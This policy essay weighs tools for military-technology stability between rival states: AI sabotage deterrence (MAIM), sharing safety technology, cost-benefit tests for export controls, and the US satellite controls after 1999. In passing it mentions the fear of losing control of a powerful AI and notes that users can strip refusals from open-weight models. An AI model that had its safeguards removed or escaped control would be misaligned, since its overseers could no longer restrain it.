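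Narrow bans on use have also worked before. In 1995 parties to the convention that hosts the autonomous-weapons talks banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, and no army is known to have fielded them since. But blinding lasers were of little use to anyone, whereas armed forces think autonomy will win battles, especially where an enemy can jam radio links.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

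Deterrence does not require a formal agreement between rivals. Ordinary deterrence already covers AI, since a government that used AI to attack a nuclear power would face the same retaliation as one that used older tools. In 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a new form aimed at AI projects themselves, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

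Hendrycks and his co-authors start from the fear that one state might build an AI so capable that it could dominate all the others, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals would try to stop the project before either happened, starting with espionage and moving on to covert tampering with the training run, open cyberattacks on power and cooling, and, as a last resort, bombing the data centre. If every state expects this, none has much reason to race for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that states are already close to this position. They want to make it more stable by spelling out the steps of escalation, building large data centres away from cities, and giving rivals enough transparency to avoid mistaken attacks.

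Data centres are vulnerable. Drone strikes damaged Amazon's facilities in the Gulf in March 2026, during the war with Iran. But a government may still be unable to threaten sabotage credibly.

Erica Lonergan's research on coercion in cyberspace suggests that cyber threats may be a weak way to coerce an opponent. An attacker usually has to break into a network months in advance, can't be sure how much damage the attack will do, and often causes only temporary harm. Describing the threat precisely enough to be believed also shows the victim what to repair, so the attack may no longer work once it is revealed, whereas a missile can be displayed without becoming less threatening.

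Other critics, including several analysts at RAND, reject the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an obvious attack, whereas under MAIM a state would have to strike first, against research that might have civilian purposes, at a moment that nobody can define clearly. Jason Ross Arnold adds that governments could miss a breakthrough that needed little hardware, or mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance.

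A calculation shows how common such mistakes could be. Suppose a rival has 50 large AI sites and one has a project that crosses the line. Intelligence agencies correctly flag a dangerous site 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flag a harmless one 5 per cent of the time. On average, they will flag 0.9 dangerous sites and about 2.5 harmless ones, so nearly three out of four alarms will be false. These numbers are invented, but if agencies sometimes flag harmless sites, false alarms will outnumber real ones whenever dangerous projects are rare enough.

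Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in an article later in 2025. They argue that the most dangerous projects would be hard to hide, because they need huge data centres and many employees at companies that foreign spies can penetrate. They would draw the line at AI that carries out AI research without people, and point out that nuclear deterrence has also survived with vague red lines. They also ask what the critics would do instead, arguing that a treaty without enforcement would be weaker and an unrestrained race more dangerous.

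The reply is stronger on whether rivals could see the progress than on where they should draw the line. AI companies are automating their research gradually, so a rival would have to choose a threshold and persuade everyone that it mattered. Also, if sabotage costs much less than war, then in Bas and Coe's model smaller shifts in power become worth attacking over. A world that accepted MAIM might therefore have fewer bids for dominance but many more attacks, any of which could escalate.

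Stuxnet, the nearest precedent, did not deter Iran from enriching uranium. Fear of sabotage may make governments a little more cautious about a sudden attempt at dominance, mostly because they cannot rule sabotage out. Threatening sabotage as a declared policy would probably reduce stability, at least until the rivals could agree on what they were forbidding.

### Sharing safety technology with a rival

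A government can also make a rival's weapons safer. The best-known example involves the permissive action link, an electronic lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working without a code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s and wanted the Soviet Union to have similar ones, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would kill Americans. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear it.

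Pakistan was harder to help. After the September 2001 attacks, American officials worried that terrorists or rogue officers might seize a Pakistani nuclear weapon. Washington spent about $100 million on helicopters, fences, detectors and training, but it did not share its own weapon locks. Officials feared that sharing them would reveal too much about American weapons and might breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistanis suspected that an American lock would contain a hidden off switch.

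Jeffrey Ding, who has studied several such cases, finds that the technology's complexity matters. Explaining the principle may be enough for a simple device, but a complicated one requires engineers to work together for a long time, which takes trust and risks exposing secrets. The difficulty is again tacit knowledge, though here the supplier wants the recipient to learn.

Rivals share many AI safety problems. If a Chinese warning system misclassifies a satellite launch as an attack, Americans are in as much danger as anyone. The American and Chinese governments have planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models as part of their dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

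The objection to sharing AI safety methods with rivals is that safer AI is usually also more useful. A lock on a nuclear weapon doesn't increase its range or accuracy, but a method that stops a targeting system from confusing buses with tanks makes the system more effective, and a general who trusts it will deploy it sooner. Sharing detailed test results could also show a rival which failures the tests miss.

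Governments could reduce this risk by sharing only what gives a rival little help on the battlefield, such as checks that keep a person in charge of a launch, ways to make a system shut down safely, and accounts of past false alarms. They could withhold techniques for recognising targets, which would help a rival much more. Much research on AI safety is already public, so the most useful thing to share may be which published methods have failed in practice.

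### How much stability the tools have added

No AI system is known to have played a decisive part in a nuclear crisis, so nobody can say how the agreements on military AI would perform in such a crisis. The agreements have so far done very little to change what armed forces do. The 2024 statement on nuclear use is probably the most valuable, because it concerns the worst outcome and both governments have their own reasons to keep to it. The incident channel could become more important if officials define its purpose and practise using it.

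Older, more general tools have done much more. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days with missiles, aircraft and many drones. The fighting stopped on 10 May after Pakistan's director of military operations called his Indian counterpart on a hotline that dates from 1971. American pressure also helped, though the two governments still dispute how much. But the hotline worked without an agreed definition of a drone or an autonomous weapon.

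Nuclear deterrence remains the largest source of stability, and AI has not so far given any state a way around it. As long as submarines stay hidden, a rival's better software does not make a first strike attractive. Governments can protect this stability on their own with quieter boats, more reliable communications and launch procedures that leave time to check a warning. These measures cost far more than diplomacy, but unlike the agreement in Shenzhen, they do not depend on how Xi and Trump each understood their promises.

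## Weighing the risk of instability against the cost of prevention

Governments need some way to decide how much to spend on quieter submarines and how much on export controls. Montgomery asks policymakers to weigh the likelihood of instability against the cost of preventing a technology's spread, but does not say how. Scott Farrow and Stuart Shapiro observe in *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations* that security rules have largely escaped the cost-benefit analysis that the US government requires for other major rules. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *National Security Spending Doesn't Have to Clear Cost-Benefit Test*, the White House budget office leaves nearly all homeland-security rules out of its yearly totals because the likelihood and severity of a future attack are conjecture.

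The chance that a rival's new technology will lead to war is at least as uncertain. But a government judges that chance every time it allows or blocks a sale, and a simple calculation can show which guesses the judgement depends on.

### A rule for a single control

A control prevents a war only if several things would otherwise have happened in turn. The rival would have got the technology, adopted it, transformed its forces around it, and upset the balance so badly that war followed. Let s, a, t and w be the chances of these steps, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened. If H is the harm from the war and r is the share of the risk that the control removes, the control's yearly benefit is

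B = s × a × t × w × r × H

The yearly cost, C, includes lost sales and the research they would have paid for, strain with allies, retaliation such as China's limits on rare earths, and the push that a control gives to a rival's own industry. A control can also make war more likely, for instance if the rival decides to fight before it falls further behind. If q is this added yearly risk, the control is worth having when

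B > C + qH

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a war would cost $5 trillion and a control on military technology would cost $10 billion a year. To break even, the control must cut the yearly chance of war by 0.2 percentage points, which is its yearly cost divided by the cost of the war.

Suppose the rival has an 80 per cent chance of getting the technology, a 50 per cent chance of then adopting it and a 30 per cent chance of then transforming its forces, and that the new balance would bring a 5 per cent chance of war each year. Multiplying these gives a yearly risk of 0.6 per cent. A control that halves this risk passes the test, but small changes in the assumptions reverse the result.

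| Assumption | Cut in yearly risk | Yearly benefit | Result at $10 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The control removes half the risk | 0.3 points | $15 billion | Passes |
| It also adds 0.1 points of risk | 0.2 points net | $10 billion net | Breaks even |
| Instead, half the feared spread would never have led to adoption | 0.15 points | $7.5 billion | Fails |

The last row describes recipients like Libya, which barely unpacked its centrifuge parts. Errors in the four chances also multiply, so if officials overstate each one by half, they will overstate the risk fivefold. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, by John Mueller and Mark Stewart, argues that American officials made a cruder mistake by adding probabilities that they should have multiplied.

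The the size of the harm matters as much as its probability. If one in ten such wars turned nuclear and cost $100 trillion, close to a year of world output, the average harm would be $14.5 trillion, and the control would need to cut the yearly risk by only 0.07 points. But a larger harm, H, cannot justify a control that adds as much risk as it removes, because H multiplies both the added and the removed risk.

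### When nobody knows the odds

No government can measure the yearly chance of a great-power war to a tenth of a percentage point, but break-even analysis doesn't require it to. Officials work out how large the benefit of prevention would have to be to cover its cost, then judge whether a benefit that large is plausible.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw the review of federal regulations in President Obama's first term, is the method's best-known advocate. Sunstein (2024) describes a rear-visibility rule for cars that the government adopted partly for benefits it could not price, such as sparing parents the anguish of having killed their own child.

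In *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, LaTourrette and Willis (2007) applied the method to a plan to require stricter identity documents at America's land borders. They estimated the threat with an insurance-industry model that covered dozens of kinds of attack on several thousand targets and used probabilities supplied by a panel of experts. The model put expected losses from terrorism at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year. The rule would pay for itself if it cut those losses by 7 to 13 per cent, which implies a cost of about $350 million a year. If the true threat were half as large, the required cut would double to 14 to 26 per cent. LaTourrette and Willis stress that these percentages are what the rule needs to achieve, not predictions of its effect.

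A similar check works for war. Suppose officials put the chance of a major war with a rival, from all causes, at 1 per cent a year. The $10 billion control would then have to remove a fifth of that risk, which is a lot to expect from restrictions on one technology when the two countries also disagree over territory and alliances. The 0.6 per cent in the worked example seems high by this standard, because it would mean that a single technology accounts for more than half the danger.

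In *Breaking Bad*, a reply to Sunstein, Farber (2014) doubts that officials who cannot estimate a risk can reliably set upper and lower limits on it. Agencies failed to foresee that terrorists would fly airliners into buildings or that a tsunami could cause a nuclear meltdown. Farber also warns against asking only whether the benefit will probably exceed the cost. A control with a 90 per cent chance of being worth $2 billion a year and a 10 per cent chance of being worth $100 billion would probably fail to cover a cost of $10 billion, but its average benefit is $11.8 billion.

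These are good reasons to examine the worst cases separately, but they do not justify every control that might prevent a catastrophe. Farber worries mainly that agencies will ignore unlikely disasters. Officials who license exports may instead give such disasters too much weight, since it is easier to blame them for approving a harmful sale than for blocking a harmless one.

### The same money spent on containment

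A control that passes the test may still be a poor use of the money. Suppose the government instead spends the $10 billion on better-hidden launchers and more reliable communications, and this halves the chance of war once the rival has transformed its forces. The benefit is again $15 billion. The launchers also help if the rival develops the technology by itself, and building them gives the rival no reason to cut off trade. Other forms of containment, such as missile defences and looser launch rules, add risks of their own.

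Prevention and containment are each worth less once the other is in place. If the control cuts the yearly risk from 0.6 to 0.3 per cent, the launchers can only cut it from 0.3 to 0.15 per cent. That further cut is worth $7.5 billion, which is less than the launchers cost. A government that has already bought one of these measures should therefore not buy the other at the same price.

Splitting the money between prevention and containment may be best if the first few billion dollars spent on each achieve most of the effect. If $5 billion spent on either measure removed 40 per cent of the risk, spending $5 billion on each would reduce the risk to 0.216 per cent. The benefit would be $19.2 billion for the same $10 billion.

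Climate policy involves a similar choice between cutting emissions and adapting to a warmer world. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation. A comparable figure for military technology would help, but export controls and missile shelters have different budgets and different congressional oversight committees.

### What a delay is worth

Most controls only delay a technology, and the value of a delay depends largely on how the government uses it. Suppose a rival's new sensors would expose a country's missile launchers, and building better-hidden launchers would take four years. At the hypothetical risk of 0.6 per cent a year, the expected harm is $30 billion for each year the launchers are exposed, or $120 billion over the four years.

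A control that delays the sensors by three years costs $30 billion. If the government waits until the sensors arrive before it starts building launchers, the four dangerous years come three years later. With future harm discounted at 3 per cent a year, the delay saves about $10 billion, which is less than the control costs. If building starts at once, only one dangerous year remains and the delay saves about $90 billion. This is the reasoning behind Toner's adaptation buffer. It also gives the control an end date, because the launchers are ready after four years.

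Delaying the spread of a military technology is worth more where no defence against it is possible. Each year of delay then avoids a year of danger, even if the government does nothing with the time.

### The option to lift a control

A government can lift a control later but can seldom reverse a technology's spread, so a control keeps its options open. Economists call the benefit of keeping options open "option value", and it can justify a control whose other expected benefits don't outweigh its costs.

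Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a technology is dangerous, and that controlling it would bring $40 billion of benefits a year if it is dangerous and none if it is harmless. The control would bring an average benefit of $8 billion a year but cost $10 billion a year either way. A government that had to keep it for ten years would therefore lose $20 billion on average, before discounting.

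Now suppose the government will learn from one year's experience whether the technology is dangerous. If it is harmless, the government lifts the control and has wasted $10 billion. If it is dangerous, the government keeps the control for the full ten years and gains $300 billion. The average gain is $52 billion (a fifth of $300 billion minus four-fifths of $10 billion).

The main objection is that controls can have permanent effects too. A foreign customer that loses access for a year may fund a local supplier, which will still be there when the control ends. If the new competition eventually cost the country more than $52 billion, the government would have done better not to restrict the technology.

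The argument also fails if the government is slow to act on what it learns. Each extra year of controlling a harmless technology reduces the average gain by $8 billion, so the gain disappears if the government takes more than seven and a half years to lift the control. The United States took more than 15 years to ease its controls on commercial satellites.

### American satellites after 1999

In 1996 the United States moved commercial communications satellites from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's lighter controls on dual-use goods. That year a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, recounts that an insurance broker wanted an explanation before covering more launches, and that staff from American satellite companies joined the Chinese inquiry without any US officials present. Members of Congress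 feared that this had helped China build better ballistic missiles, and Congress passed a law that put commercial satellites back on the munitions list from 15 March 1999 (Bureau of Export Administration, *2000 Foreign Policy Report*, 2000).

Congress responded with a poorly targeted law that restricted the satellites. The companies' licences had covered the satellites but not the advice they gave about the rocket, so existing rules already prohibited that advice, and the government fined them heavily.

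American manufacturers then lost world market share. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) compared their share before and after the change.

| American share of | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% |
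| Those launched to geostationary orbit | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% |

The laboratory surveyed 202 companies and business units, which reported losing $2.35 billion of foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. Complying with the rules cost the industry another $49 million a year. The State Department refused fewer than 1 per cent of licence applications, and most of the lost sales resulted from long waits. European firms began to advertise satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained no parts covered by America's International Traffic in Arms Regulations. In 2003, according to The Space Review, the operator Arabsat chose Europe's Astrium over Lockheed Martin, its usual supplier, mainly because it feared American export rules.

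Space Daily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* cites a trade association's estimate of $21 billion in lost revenue from 1999 to 2009, a yearly rate roughly three times the survey's.

Hoffner argues that the controls get too much of the blame. The industry counts revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order, so some of the early decline reflected orders placed under the old rules. The decline also coincided with the dot-com crash and the 2001 recession, and two large American satellite operators, Iridium and Globalstar, went bankrupt around that time. By 2009 the American share was returning to its earlier level, and it reached 69 per cent in 2013 with the controls still in force. The leading "ITAR-free" satellite contained American parts that suppliers had shipped without the right licences, and its maker had scrapped the line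 by 2013.

Hoffner is probably right about finished satellites. The recovery is weaker evidence about the smaller firms that make parts, because a foreign manufacturer that redesigns its product to avoid an American component may never return to it. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), about 40 per cent of the 995 organisations that exported under the controls reported at least one kind of harm, and 128 respondents said the controls had helped to create foreign competitors. These companies wanted looser rules, so their answers are somewhat less reliable, but several described particular products and the customers they had lost.

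The satellite controls cost about $640 million a year in lost sales and compliance, so to break even against a $5 trillion war, they needed to cut the yearly risk by only about one in 8,000. But the relevant benefit is only what munitions controls added to the Commerce Department's lighter ones. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) found that keeping commonly available satellites on the munitions list brought "no noticeable benefit to national security". Other countries sold equivalents under looser rules. The departments also thought strict controls could harm security somewhat, because when foreign buyers avoided American parts, Washington knew less about what they were building.

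The two departments could not act on these findings because the 1998 law had ended the president's power to take satellites off the munitions list. Commercial satellites were the only dual-use goods Congress treated this way. Congress restored the power in early 2013, and the change took effect in November 2014. Most communications satellites moved to the Commerce Department's list, while military satellites and the most capable imaging satellites stayed on the munitions list. Sales to China remained banned. The reform therefore kept the part of the policy with the clearest security purpose and removed much of the burden on trade with allies, a change the government could have made years earlier.

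Nobody seems to have measured whether the controls slowed China's own space programme, and Hoffner recommends studying this. The official surveys counted lost American sales in detail but cannot show what the United States gained in return.

### Substitutes, signals and leverage

Montgomery wants officials to consider how a buyer will respond before they restrict an export. The buyer may turn to another seller, or beg for the technology, steal it or copy it. In the worked example, the control breaks even if it removes a third of the risk. If the rival can replace more than two-thirds of what the control denies it, the control won't break even, however well customs officers enforce it. American space companies reported 262 competing foreign products to the Air Force Research Laboratory, nearly two-thirds of them European, so many buyers had other suppliers.

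A control can also signal that a technology is worth having. A rival's planners can use a published list of performance limits to work out what American officials consider militarily important. This matters little for a technology that everyone already wants, such as advanced chips, but it could matter for an obscure component. Officials might do better to restrict such a component through private agreements with its few makers, although secret rules are harder to challenge when they are wrong.

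A seller that refuses a sale may also give up the leverage that comes from the buyer's dependence. That leverage lasts only if the product needs continuing support and the seller is willing to withhold it. Fighter aircraft constantly need new parts from their maker, so they can give a seller more lasting leverage than satellites, which need few once in orbit.

### Limits built into the product

The cheapest measure Montgomery recommends is security by design, which means building limits on misuse into a product before it goes on sale. Makers of civilian GPS receivers, for example, have long programmed them to stop working at the speeds and heights of a ballistic missile, typically above about 1,900 kilometres an hour and 18 kilometres. Drivers and hikers never notice these limits. Some Japanese machine tools lock themselves if moved without the maker's permission. The lock makes it harder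 to resell the tools to a weapons factory, but it would not have stopped Toshiba Machine, which knew where its machines were going.

Such features can pass the test even if they remove little risk, because the maker keeps its customers. A feature that removed a tenth of the risk in the worked example would be worth $3 billion a year. If it cost $1 billion, it would return $3 per dollar spent, twice the return on the export control.

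But the limits are only as strong as the product's resistance to tampering. A skilled engineer can build a GPS receiver without the speed limit, and users can remove the refusals from an open-weight AI model. Buyers may also distrust features they cannot inspect. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in the H20 chip, which Nvidia denied installing. Sellers can reduce this suspicion by letting buyers examine how a feature works, provided the feature does not depend on secrecy.

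Designers also have to act before they know which uses will prove dangerous. A limit that software can update is more flexible than one fixed in hardware, but easier to remove.

### Setting, reviewing and ending a control

The satellite case suggests some rules for any new control:

- Officials state in advance how large a cut in risk would justify the cost, and which step towards war they expect to interrupt.
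- The control describes goods by measurable performance and treats allies differently from rivals.
- The government names the defences that it will build during the delay, and pays for them.
- An office that does not issue the licences regularly checks what foreign sellers offer, which sales the country has lost, and what the rival has done with the technology.
- The president can ease the control without a new law.
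- The control expires after a fixed period, such as three years, unless officials make a fresh case for it.

Regular reviews are cheap. The 2012 satellite study cost the Defense Department about $876,000. Companies had reported losing roughly that much in foreign sales every half day, on average. Almost 60 per cent of the remedies companies suggested in the 2007 survey involved updating the control lists more often.

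Expiry dates are harder to get right, because they do little if renewal requires no new evidence. Under the US Export Administration Act of 1979, controls imposed for foreign-policy reasons lapsed after a year unless the president extended them and reported to Congress, but presidents extended many of them year after year. The act itself expired in 1994 and, after a brief revival, again in 2001. Presidents kept its controls in force under emergency powers until Congress passed a replacement in 2018.

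A fixed date also lets a rival wait for the controls to expire, and gives companies a regular occasion to lobby. Officials can reduce both problems by tying expiry to a condition, such as the completion of the defences or the arrival of an equivalent foreign product. The Stanford rule for computers worked this way, since its threshold had to rise as the computers anyone could buy improved. A final date is still useful as a backstop, because officials may disagree for years about whether a condition has been met. The 1998 satellite law had neither a condition nor a date, so the controls stayed in place until Congress changed them.
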